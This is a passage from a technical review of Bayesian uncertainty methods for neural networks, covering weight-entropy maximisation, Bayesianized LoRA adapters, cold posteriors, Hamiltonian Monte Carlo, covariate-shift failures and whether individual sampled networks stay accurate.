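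Miani and colleagues also report that the loss-projected version was better calibrated on the small data sets, but their figures can't be correct under the usual definition of expected calibration error. On CIFAR-10, the point estimate had an average confidence of 95.2% and an accuracy of 89.4%. The gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin is at most the sum of their distances from 100%, so the expected calibration error is at most 0.048 + 0.106 = 0.154, but they report 0.703. The loss-projected version had an average confidence of 70.1% and an accuracy of 85.5%, so its calibration error was at least 0.154, no better than the point estimate's. The loss-projected version's log loss of 2.643 was also worse than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability.

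The projected posterior also assumes that the training outcomes contain little noise. In the one-weight model with measurements 1, 2 and 3, any change to the weight changes the training predictions, so the null space contains no nonzero change. Every sampled weight is therefore 1.5, and the spread at x = 10 is 0 instead of the correct 5. The method treats the point estimate's training predictions as certain, which is reasonable for clearly labelled photographs but not for noisy measurements. Miani and colleagues say its use on noisy data remains unresolved.

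A follow-up, *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025), relaxes this assumption. It splits the weight space into two subspaces, one that changes the function within the range of the training data and one that changes it outside that range, and learns the distribution over both with a variational objective. Noise in the first subspace can represent uncertainty about the training predictions, which the projected posterior rules out.

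### The widest distribution that still fits

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, start from the opposite complaint, that the usual weight distributions are too narrow. Weight decay and tuning on held-out data both favour small, similar weights, although other networks may fit the data just as well and give very different answers elsewhere. Their method, maximum weight entropy, chooses the distribution q that minimises

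E_q[L(w)] − λH(q),

where L is the average training loss, H(q) = −E_q[log q(w)] is the entropy of the distribution and λ sets the balance. The first term is the average loss of the sampled members, not the loss of the pooled prediction. Variational learning has the same objective if the prior is uniform over a bounded region. With a Gaussian prior, the divergence term stops rewarding a weight's width once it reaches the prior's.

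The centre stays at a trained network w̄, and the method learns only a width φ_k for each weight, with draws w = w̄ + φ ∘ z. Doubling the width of any weight adds the same amount to the entropy, but the effect on the loss depends on the weight. Consider a linear model with squared error, and let a_k² be the average square of the input that weight k multiplies. Noise in that weight raises the average loss by a_k²φ_k². Balancing this against an entropy reward of λ log φ_k² gives

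φ_k² = λ / a_k².

If λ = 0.01, a weight whose input has an average square of 1 gets a width of 0.1, and a weight whose input has an average square of 0.0001 gets a width of 10. On training data, each adds a variance of 0.01 to the output. But if the second weight's input rises to 1 on an unfamiliar example, its noise has a standard deviation of 10 at the output, so the members disagree strongly.

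In a deep network, the inputs to each layer are the outputs of the neurons before it. De Mathelin and colleagues extended the result to fully connected networks under an assumption about the activation function, and found the predicted inverse relation in a small trained classifier. Neurons that are nearly inactive on the training data therefore act as detectors for unfamiliar inputs. In their experiments, they replaced the entropy with the sum of the widths because the logarithm made early training steps too large. In the linear model, this change makes φ_k proportional to 1/a_k² instead of 1/a_k, which puts even more of the noise on the weights that multiply the outputs of nearly inactive neurons.

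Independent noise can't represent correlated weights, such as those on two neurons that always have the same output. A second version of the method rotates each layer's noise to align with the main directions of variation in the neurons' outputs. In the linear model, the rotated noise has at least as much entropy as independent noise at the same average loss. This version takes about twice as much computation, and de Mathelin and colleagues developed it only for fully connected layers.

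When the task was counting vehicles in webcam images, the rotation accounted for most of the difference. The table gives AUROCs for detecting three kinds of unfamiliar image.

| Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble | Independent noise | Rotated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cameras not used in training | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Large vehicle blocking the view | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Later in a day of worsening weather | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

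The weather case is the best argument for wide distributions. By about 17:30, raindrops on the lens were hiding many cars. The deep ensemble's intervals stayed narrow, while those of maximum weight entropy had been widening since 17:00. Detecting the new cameras is a more doubtful success, because it doesn't show that the counts were wrong. As de Mathelin and colleagues point out, a user might hope that a network trained on five cameras would work on others.

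They also entered the method with independent noise in OpenOOD, an image-classification benchmark with more than thirty competing methods. The table gives the method's rank by average AUROC.

| Unfamiliar images | One trained network | Five trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Classes withheld from training | 3rd | 1st |
| Similar images from other data sets | 2nd | 1st |
| Very different images | 8th | 3rd |

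The method was among the top three in all configurations only when it used five networks, although the paper's summary omits this condition. With one network, it still nearly matched a deep ensemble of five on the first two tasks.

Maximum weight entropy with rotated noise was less accurate than a deep ensemble on familiar data. De Mathelin and colleagues tested both on eight regression data sets, training on the middle half of each and treating the rest as unfamiliar. On held-out data from the middle half, the average log loss was −0.69 for the ensemble and −0.33 for maximum weight entropy. (The log loss of a numerical prediction can be negative, and lower is better.) The prediction intervals from maximum weight entropy were on average more than 50 times as wide as the ensemble's.

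To remedy this, they cap the noise after training at a level chosen on held-out data. This brought the log loss to −0.71 and made the intervals 1.19 times as wide as the ensemble's. They recommend using the full distribution to detect unfamiliar inputs and the capped one to make predictions. But then the networks whose disagreement flags an unfamiliar input are ones nobody would use for prediction, so the disagreement no longer comes from equally acceptable networks.

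### One noise level for an adapter

With low-rank adapters (LoRA), any noise can be confined to a small set of trained weights. To adapt a large language model to a task, the user freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction BA, called the adapter, so that the new matrix is W₀ + BA. B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows, typically eight.

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turns a trained adapter into a distribution using a single number, σ. The method rewrites the adapter's weight update BA as an equal product B′A′, where the columns of B′ are perpendicular and have lengths d_i, and adds noise with standard deviation σ/d_i to row i of A′. Multiplying by B′ cancels the d_i, so the noise in the full weights has standard deviation σ in every direction the adapter can reach. Enlarging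 B and shrinking A by the same factor leaves the distribution unchanged, which avoids the dependence on arbitrary scaling that Pal and Rai found in Laplace approximations.

The method then looks for the largest σ that satisfies

|E[loss with noise] − loss without noise| ≤ ε.

The expectation is over draws of the noise, so the condition applies to the average loss of the sampled members. Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.3% of the original loss. If the original loss is 0.1 nats, the members' average may rise by only 0.0003 nats. They measured the loss on 500 training questions, using the adapter's own answers as labels, so it shows whether the members keep those answers, not whether the answers are correct.

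The search is a bisection that starts with the range 0.001 to 0.015 and tests the midpoint, 0.008. If the loss changes too much, 0.008 becomes the upper limit and the next test is at 0.0045. If that value passes, it becomes the lower limit and the next test is at 0.00625. Five tests narrow the range to less than 0.0005. The chosen values averaged between about 0.003 and 0.006, depending on the task and the adapter.

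No step of the search requires a gradient. The search took 1,452 seconds on BoolQ, which has about 9,400 yes-or-no training questions, while training the adapter took 6,489 seconds. On a task with only 640 training questions, the search was slower than training, taking 1,203 seconds compared with 338.

On a mixture of six reasoning tasks, pooling ten draws lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion weights, from 86.7% to 86.5%, and its expected calibration error from 4.7% to 1.1%. Results for three other language models were similar, with accuracy losses of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Applying the same σ to the last layer alone gave the same accuracy and calibration error, and took 182 seconds instead of 1,114 for the full adapter.

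The shape of the noise mattered less than in maximum weight entropy. Noise in all directions of the full weight matrices, with its own search for σ, gave 75.6% accuracy on one task, compared with 77.8% for the standard version. On most of the other tasks, the difference was below one percentage point. These accuracies are for the pooled prediction. The only evidence of single members' accuracy is the condition that limits their average loss on the 500 questions.

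### Turning the noise down

In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained the adapter with IVON instead of adding noise afterwards. They adapted Llama 2 (7 billion weights) to six reasoning tasks and compared IVON with AdamW. They evaluated IVON both at the centre of the learned distribution and by pooling the predictions of ten draws.

| | AdamW | IVON, centre | IVON, ten draws pooled |
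|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of six tasks | 76.1% | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Calibration error, average of six tasks | 21.8% | 17.2% | 10.6% |
| Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 66.7% | 69.9% | 66.3% |
| Calibration error, ARC-Challenge | 31.4% | 25.8% | 10.7% |

The pooled prediction is, on average, more accurate and better calibrated than AdamW's. However, it is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the prediction from the centre of its own distribution, and 3.6 points less accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The accuracy gain therefore comes from training with noise, and sampling afterwards loses part of it. Cong and colleagues suspect that ten draws are too few. More draws would make the pooled prediction less erratic but would not change the accuracy of a single member.

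Users can reduce the noise by multiplying all the variances by a factor τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 every draw is the centre, and at τ = 1 the noise has its full learned width. At τ = 0.25, each standard deviation is half its learned size, and the average member's extra loss is a quarter as large as at τ = 1 if the quadratic approximation of the loss holds. As τ rose from 0 to 1, the pooled prediction's error rate increased and its log loss fell on all but a few tasks. Changing τ requires no retraining, so users can tune it on held-out questions.

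### Agreement on familiar data

All these conditions concern familiar data, and networks that fit it equally well can behave very differently on other data. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph as w₁ × grass + w₂ × shape, where the two features measure how much the background looks like grass and how much the animal looks like a dog. If every dog in the training data stands on grass, both features are 1 for every dog, so a target score of 1 requires only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. If the point estimate is w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1, the classifier recognises dogs mainly by the grass.

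A dog on a carpet has a grass feature of 0 and a score of w₂. If the noise raises one weight exactly as much as it lowers the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly all members score the dog between 0 and 0.2, and they agree on the wrong answer. With a standard deviation of 1, they disagree widely. Both distributions fit the training data perfectly, so no condition on the training loss can distinguish them.

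In the projected posterior, the prior precision sets the width in such directions. Maximum weight entropy keeps widening the noise as long as training runs and the validation loss stays acceptable. De Mathelin and colleagues defend this by arguing that, without further assumptions about the true function, nobody can rule out a network that fits the data and gives extreme outputs elsewhere. The argument is consistent, but it leads to very large uncertainty just outside the training data, even where the predictions are good. They suggest capping the noise if the user will assume that the true function changes smoothly.

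Training-free Bayesianization tends to do the opposite, because it uses one σ for all directions. The directions that affect the training loss most therefore limit the noise in all the others. In the dog example, keeping the standard deviation of the sum at 0.05 limits the standard deviation of each weight's noise to 0.035, and the members again all misclassify the dog on the carpet as not a dog.

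Shi and colleagues found results in line with this on unfamiliar questions. They took an adapter trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, added noise to it by their method, and tested it on other subjects.

| Questions | Accuracy, without and with noise | Calibration error, without and with noise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 88.0%, 87.8% | 6.4%, 2.7% |
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 88.5%, 87.6% | 6.3%, 3.6% |
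| College chemistry | 39.9%, 39.7% | 26.7%, 18.5% |
| College physics | 39.9%, 37.3% | 25.4%, 20.5% |

Noise more than halved the calibration error on familiar questions but removed only about a fifth of it in college physics, where most answers were wrong. (The accuracies in the last two rows varied by several points between runs, so the drop in physics may be chance.)

The tolerance is also the user's choice. Shi and colleagues proved that, if the loss is convex in σ over the range in question, their search has the same solution as a variational objective with some weight on the divergence from the prior. Bayes' rule corresponds to one such weight, but the theorem matches every weight to some tolerance, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.3%. They note that users can set a larger tolerance for an overfitted adapter, and that a limit of 1% on changes in accuracy works about as well.

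De Mathelin and colleagues accept any validation loss up to two standard errors above that of the original network. If per-example losses have a standard deviation of 1, the loss can rise by 0.04 with 2,500 validation examples but only by 0.004 with 250,000. The permitted increase therefore depends on how precisely the loss is measured rather than on how much accuracy the application can lose.

A limit on the average loss doesn't keep every member accurate. If the original loss is 0.40 and the limit is 0.44, nine members at 0.40 and one at 0.80 would average 0.44 and pass. Someone who plans to use the sampled networks individually would have to measure each one's loss on held-out data.

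## Do samples from the exact posterior stay accurate?

There is reason to expect some loss of accuracy even in networks sampled from the exact posterior. The inaccurate networks in the previous sections mostly came from Gaussian approximations, which may have contributed to the problem, but better sampling would probably not solve it completely.

The point estimate minimises the total training loss, which includes the prior's penalty on large weights. Posterior samples have a higher total loss, by an average of half a nat per weight if the posterior is Gaussian. In the one-weight model, 0.375 nats of this excess come from a worse fit to the measurements and 0.125 from the prior's penalty. For a network with 270,000 weights, roughly the size of ResNet-20, the excess is 135,000 nats. If all of it came from a worse fit to 50,000 training images, it would be 2.7 nats per image, more than the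 2.3-nat loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. But for weights that the data don't constrain, the excess comes from the prior's penalty and doesn't worsen the fit. The samples' accuracy therefore has to be measured.

Researchers can reduce the excess by lowering the temperature T in

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

At T = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior, and at T below 1 it is called a cold posterior. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as including every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. It divides a Gaussian posterior's variances, and the excess loss of its samples, by ten.

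### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10 at many temperatures. Their sampler, which added noise to SGD steps, made 1,500 passes through the data, and they pooled 27 networks saved during the run. At T = 1, the pooled prediction had worse accuracy and log loss than a single ordinary network with the same architecture, which was 92.2% accurate. Temperatures below 0.1 improved both measures markedly, and even at T = 0.0001 the pool did better than the single network. For a second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

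Wenzel and colleagues found that earlier successful papers on this kind of sampling had also used cold posteriors, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network did well at T = 1.

Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether an inaccurate sampler could explain the poor predictions at T = 1. They tested their sampler on small networks with artificial data generated from the prior, where theory guarantees that T = 1 is best on average. It agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, cold posteriors predicted better than the T = 1 posterior at every batch size from 32 to 256, so noise from small batches could not be the whole explanation. They estimated that pooling more networks would not have closed the gap either. They concluded that the sampler was accurate enough and that the posterior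 itself predicted poorly.

They then examined the prior, a Gaussian with variance 1 for every weight. A typical ResNet-20 drawn from it gives high probability to the same few classes whatever the image shows, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing data. But no other variance they tried removed the effect. In a separate experiment with simpler networks, the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider. They suspected that the prior caused the effect but could not show it.

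One experiment followed a single network instead of a pool. The network was trained normally, sampling ran from its trained weights for 500 passes, and then normal training resumed. The network regained its usual accuracy, so ordinary training could still recover from the changes sampling had made.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself on a ResNet-20, using 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips). Each sample took about an hour and 70,248 gradient evaluations. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept 240 per chain, for a total of 720 networks. The run was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, about 2,400 times as many as they needed for a deep ensemble of 50 networks. They wanted a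 reference for judging faster methods and did not propose this one for practical use.

The table gives their accuracies at T = 1. All rows except the last are for pooled predictions. The corrupted images are the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and accuracy on them is averaged over the types and strengths of damage.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
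| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Noisy training steps (Langevin dynamics) | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Diagonal Gaussian, variational | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

On clean images, the near-exact posterior gave the best pooled prediction. Its pooled confidence also detected photographs of house numbers better than the deep ensemble's did, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853.

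Even this run may not represent the exact posterior. If chains explore the same distribution, the variation between them should match the variation within each. By this measure, the chains agreed closely on 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 but clearly disagreed on some individual weights, so each chain had missed part of weight space. Izmailov and colleagues found no sign that this affected the predictions, but note that nobody can rule out large unexplored regions.

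### Single samples and the pool

The high accuracy in the first row of the table is for the samples' pooled predictions. Izmailov and colleagues describe the individual samples as inferior to ordinarily trained networks. They explain that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws networks from a certain suboptimal level of the training loss, as expected from the half nat per weight. On clean test images, pooling more than makes up for the difference.

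The clearest results for single samples come from a smaller network trained on MNIST digits. On clean digits, all methods had very similar accuracy. With strong noise added to the test images, the ordinary network was right almost 60% of the time and a single posterior sample only about 20%. Samples drawn at T = 0.001 did about as well as the ordinary network.

The samples can also be badly overconfident. For some CIFAR-10 images, the probability of the correct class was near 1 in some samples and near 0 in others. Suppose that seven of ten members give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and three give it 0.01. The pooled prediction is reasonably uncertain, with a probability of 0.70 and a log loss of 0.36. The members' average log loss is 1.39, almost four times as high. The pool can therefore be well calibrated even when its members are unsuitable for use alone. Izmailov and colleagues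 suggest that the wide prior causes the overconfidence, because large weights produce extreme probabilities and the data do not rule them out.

### Data augmentation

These results seem to contradict those of Wenzel and colleagues, who had used nearly the same architecture. The main difference was that only Wenzel and colleagues had used data augmentation, which adds randomly flipped and shifted copies of the training images. Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation. They also compared batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. The table gives pooled accuracy.

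| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped with data augmentation and hurt without it, regardless of the network's normalisation. A likely reason is that the posterior is calculated for 50,000 images, although the network is trained on many versions of each. If those versions carry extra information, the posterior at T = 1 is too wide, and a lower temperature partly corrects it. Izmailov and colleagues call this correction arguably reasonable.

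Augmentation cannot explain the result on the film reviews, because that experiment used none. Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81% accuracy at T = 1, but Izmailov and colleagues obtained 85.5% using the earlier code with its default settings. In their own Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on the reviews, accuracy and log loss were both best at T = 1.

This is good evidence that the Bayesian posterior need not predict poorly, but weaker evidence that sampling at T = 1 gives the most accurate classifier available. Augmentation raised accuracy in every comparison in the table, and the best result combined it with a cold posterior. The single network of Wenzel and colleagues, trained with augmentation, reached 92.2%, compared with 89.6% for the pool of posterior samples. The two networks differed in some layers, and the posterior samples used only 40,960 training images, but a practitioner would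 still have chosen the single network.

### Corrupted images

On corrupted images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell from first place to last, slightly behind the single network. The methods that approximate the posterior less closely all did better. This was surprising because people had often cited those methods' good results on such images as an argument for Bayesian methods.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to weights that the training data do not constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black (zero), so any weight that multiplies one has no effect on the training predictions. Its posterior is therefore identical to its prior, and each sampled network has a random value for it. In the point estimate, the weight is close to zero because weight decay shrinks any weight that does not improve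 the fit.

Suppose a hidden unit has 100 inputs from such pixels, each weight has a prior variance of 0.2, and a corruption changes every one of these pixels to 1 or −1. The unit then receives an extra input with a standard deviation of about 4.5 across the sampled networks, compared with almost nothing in the point estimate. Averaging over the members doesn't remove this disturbance. If the unit has a ReLU activation and would otherwise receive 0, its average output rises from 0 to about 1.8, because ReLU cuts off only the negative half of the noise.

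The argument about always-black pixels also applies to any combination of inputs that stays constant in the training data, and approximately to one that hardly varies. For example, neighbouring pixels in a smooth image are nearly equal, so the training data barely constrain how a network responds to differences between them. Noise creates such differences throughout the image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed the prediction on MNIST by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The point estimate was very robust to this noise, but the pooled posterior samples were not. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

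On images with the strongest pixelation, the ResNet-20 samples from the earlier study had a pooled accuracy of 44%, compared with 69% for the point estimate. On clean images, the pooled samples beat the point estimate by more than five percentage points. On foggy or brightened MNIST digits, samples of a small convolutional network under one common prior did no better than chance, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The same mechanism can reduce accuracy on uncorrupted data if a very small training set does not vary in some of the directions in which the test set varies.

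Deep ensembles avoid this problem because each member is a point estimate, with these weights near zero. SWAG and dropout also stay close to ordinary training. The robustness of these methods is therefore not evidence that they approximate the posterior well, and it may indicate that they approximate it poorly.

Lowering the temperature only partly solves the problem. In the follow-up, T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but gave worse results on brightened and striped digits, with no significant gain on average. A more targeted fix changes the first layer's prior, giving each direction a variance proportional to how much the training inputs vary along it, plus a small constant. This made the samples competitive with deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the samples were still less accurate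 than the point estimate. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior helped little without a further change.

Shrinking the random weights on inactive inputs protects the predictions, but it also removes a warning, and the accuracy figures don't measure that loss. De Mathelin and colleagues deliberately create such weights in maximum weight entropy because they make the ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar images. Whether shrinking them is worthwhile depends on whether the user wants a prediction for a damaged image or a warning that something is wrong with it.

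### Chains started from trained networks

Later samplers avoid most of the computation by starting near good networks. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, first train a deep ensemble in the normal way and then start one chain from each member. The chain moves through weight space at constant speed, and the gradient only changes its direction:

dw = u dt, with |u| = 1,

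where u turns towards lower loss and also receives small random turns. With the right scaling, the chain visits weights in proportion to their posterior density. Each chain takes 50,000 steps to settle and tune itself, then 10,000 more, of which the user keeps 100 or 1,000. At two gradients per step, this comes to 120,000 gradients per chain, about a ninth of what the leading alternative needed.

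Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues describe the method's total time as about twice that of a deep ensemble, but on their six small regression tasks it took two to five times as long. It had a better log loss than the deep ensemble on all six. They also reported intermediate results for classification, and the table includes some of these as test accuracies.

| Task and number of weights | Average trained network | One chain, pooled | Deep ensemble | All chains, pooled |
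|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 7,452 | 74.2% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 61,706 | 89.0% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Film reviews, 55,778 | 77.9% | 75.4% | 78.1% | 78.2% |

The second accuracy column is for a pool of many samples, so it doesn't measure how accurate a single sampled network is. In the last row, even the pool was less accurate than the average network before sampling. In the first row, one chain gained 2.5 percentage points over a trained network and the full set gained 14.3, so much of the gain can depend on having several starting points.

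Every gradient in this method still requires the whole training set. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, used small batches instead and let the resulting gradient noise supply the random turns. They proved that this distorts the distribution if the noise is stronger for some weights than for others, and they reduced the distortion by rescaling each weight according to a running estimate of its noise. On larger networks the chains also became unstable. Exact dynamics would conserve a quantity called the energy, so a change in energy measures the numerical error of a step. The method undoes any step whose error is above the 98th percentile of a distribution fitted to recent errors, and performance collapsed without this safeguard.

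The experiments tested the method on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights for CIFAR-10, using eight chains and 800 saved networks, and on a vision transformer with 22 million weights for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They compared it with deep ensembles and with cyclical Langevin dynamics, an older sampler that alternates between large and small steps. All figures are for pooled predictions.

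| Method | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, log loss | Transformer, accuracy | Transformer, log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | 0.303 | 76.9% | 0.986 |
| Cyclical Langevin dynamics | 91.4% | 0.258 | 76.4% | 0.782 |
| Microcanonical, small batches | 91.4% | 0.260 | 77.3% | 0.771 |

Sampling improved the log loss more clearly than the accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the older sampler did equally well. Sommer, Diao and colleagues also list a second negative log-likelihood, which is higher than the pooled log loss in every row. They don't define it separately, but it may be the average of the members' own losses, which would also be higher than the pooled loss. If so, the microcanonical members had an average loss of 0.39 on CIFAR-10, better than the 0.45 of the separately trained networks, while the transformers from cyclical Langevin dynamics averaged 3.49, worse than guessing.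 Of these two samplers, only the microcanonical one would then produce members that are usable alone, although their pooled predictions are almost equally good.

These results don't show that networks sampled from the exact posterior are accurate. The new samplers start at trained networks, run for a limited time and omit the step that would correct numerical errors. In the 2021 study, the methods based on noisy training steps made different predictions from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and performed better on corrupted images. The new samplers may do well partly because they stay near the trained networks where they start.

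### The 2026 case for sampling

In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that sampling has caught up with other Bayesian methods in computation and is about to replace them. They consider the dispute over cold posteriors largely resolved, and attribute the effect mainly to augmentation and the choice of likelihood. Their evidence is a table of results from recent papers, including the following.

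| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 0.90 (deep ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Accuracy | 0.77 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log loss | 0.56 (weight averaging) | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection AUROC | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
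| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text | 4.20 (ordinary training) | 4.40 |

The first two rows are rounded results from Sommer, Diao and colleagues. They show that sampling millions of weights need not ruin the pooled prediction, which is progress since the failures of 2020. The gains in accuracy are small, though, and the single, much smaller ResNet-20 of Wenzel and colleagues had already reached 92.2% with augmentation.

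Sampling made the language model much better at recognising out-of-distribution text, but raised its loss on English by 0.2. If the loss is measured in nats, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 18%. That may be acceptable for a system that only has to flag unusual inputs, but it is a substantial drop for one that also has to write. In that case, the user could keep the ordinary model for writing and use the samples only for flagging.

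Critics can also object that sampling takes about as long as training only once the trained starting points exist, and that prediction takes further computation. Running 800 saved networks on every input takes a hundred times as much computation as running a deep ensemble of eight. Sommer and Rügamer themselves estimate that prediction with recent sampled ensembles can take up to 1,000 times as long as with one network, even when ten processors share the work. Storage also grows with the number of networks. Eight hundred copies of the ResNet-18 take up about 36 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, and 800 copies of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 would take up about 26 terabytes.

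They reply that any organisation able to train the largest language models can also store several copies, and that everyone else can sample a small part of the network, such as a low-rank adapter. They accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for networks of this size, and defend sampling as a better approximation rather than an exact method. They also concede that the benefit for open-ended text generation is still unclear, and expect more benefit when a language model chooses among fixed answers.

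For prediction, they propose compressing the saved networks into a smaller, more informative set. Each network's accuracy would matter more in that set, because an ensemble of five can tolerate far fewer bad networks than an ensemble of 800. Their table doesn't report the accuracy of any single sampled network, so we can't tell from it how small the set could be.

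## What happens to sampled networks as the training set grows?

In theory, more training data should make sampled networks both more accurate and more alike. For samples from a Gaussian posterior, the excess total loss doesn't grow with the number of examples, so the excess per example shrinks. For the network with 270,000 weights in the previous section, the upper limit of 2.7 nats per image would fall to 0.027 with 5 million training images. The quadratic estimate d_eff/(2N) has the same upper limit, because d_eff can't exceed the number of weights.

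The one-weight model shows how the two improvements are linked. With 300 measurements at x = 1, the posterior variance is 1/301. The centre's expected squared distance from the true slope is about 1/300, because the measurements are noisy. A sampled slope has both errors, so its expected squared error is about 1/150. Ten times the data would divide all three figures by about ten. The sampled slope's expected squared error would still be about twice the centre's, but both would be negligible.

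In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) derive the same 1/N rule for Bayesian linear regression with any number of weights. They point out that the guarantee fails for networks with more weights than the data can determine. Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for such models, predicts that the pooled prediction's expected excess loss still falls as λ/N. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of weights, but for deep networks it is usually unknown. In *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, Chen and Yu (2026) state that for spread to vanish altogether, the model must be able to represent the truth and the posterior must concentrate there.

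### Directions that more data do not narrow

In a Laplace approximation with N training examples, the variance in a direction with curvature h is 1/(Nh + α), where α is the prior precision. If α is 1 and h is 0.000001, increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the variance only from 0.999 to 0.909, so the prior still mostly determines it. If h is zero, more data of the same kind does not reduce the variance at all. For example, a million more digits with black corners would not narrow the distribution over the weights on the always-black pixels that Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues studied.

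The family of distributions can also prevent the weight distribution from narrowing in the right way. With dropout, the probability of keeping a unit doesn't change as the training set grows, so training can reduce the noise only by changing the weights.

A diagonal Gaussian has the opposite problem. In the earlier example, the data determine the sum of two weights to within 0.1 but leave their difference with a standard deviation of 1.4. A hundred times more data of the same kind narrow the sum to 0.01 and leave the difference at 1.4. Variational learning then shrinks each weight's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01, which also shrinks that of the difference under the diagonal Gaussian from 0.14 to 0.014. The members become more accurate on familiar data, but they also agree more closely about the difference, even though the new data contain no information about it.

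### Networks that grow with the data

The 1/N rule assumes a fixed network, but people with more data often train a larger one. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) studies the case where the number of training examples, the number of inputs and the width of the hidden layer grow in proportion. For example, a network with 100 inputs and 70 hidden units has 7,070 weights, or 101 for each of 70 training examples. Multiplying all three numbers by ten gives 700,700 weights and 700 examples, or 1,001 weights per example.

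Restricting the hidden layer's weights to a finite list of settings made it possible to calculate the posterior exactly. For each setting, finding the output weights is a linear regression, which Bayes' rule solves exactly. The full prediction averages over the settings, counting a setting more heavily if it makes the training data more probable.

With a list of 200,000 random settings, training data always narrowed the predictions compared with the prior. In larger networks with about as many examples as hidden units, a single setting often received nearly all the weight. This may only reflect gaps in the list, since 200,000 draws cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Fisher and Marzouk therefore constructed lists of 1,000 settings that should all fit the training data equally well. These settings disagreed on new inputs, and the predictions did not narrow as the network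 and the data grew together. With 0.7 examples per input, the variance of the predictions increased.

The study didn't measure the accuracy of individual members. But their mean squared error on new inputs must have been at least as large as this growing spread, because spread can't exceed mean squared error. The construction is guaranteed to work only if there are no more training examples than input values, whereas CIFAR-10 has about 16 training images for each of its 3,072 input values. We therefore know that growth in the network can cancel the benefit of more data, but not how often this happens in practice.

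### Very small training sets

*Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared methods including deep ensembles, dropout and Flipout on training sets of different sizes. Flipout is a variational method like Bayes by Backprop, but it gives each example in a batch its own weight noise, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimates.

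One test used 25 to 200 noisy points from a sine curve. With fewer than 100 points, the ensemble and the version of Flipout that also predicts the noise fitted the training data poorly. An ordinary network did too, so sampling wasn't the main cause. The ensemble and Flipout did show large uncertainty where they were wrong.

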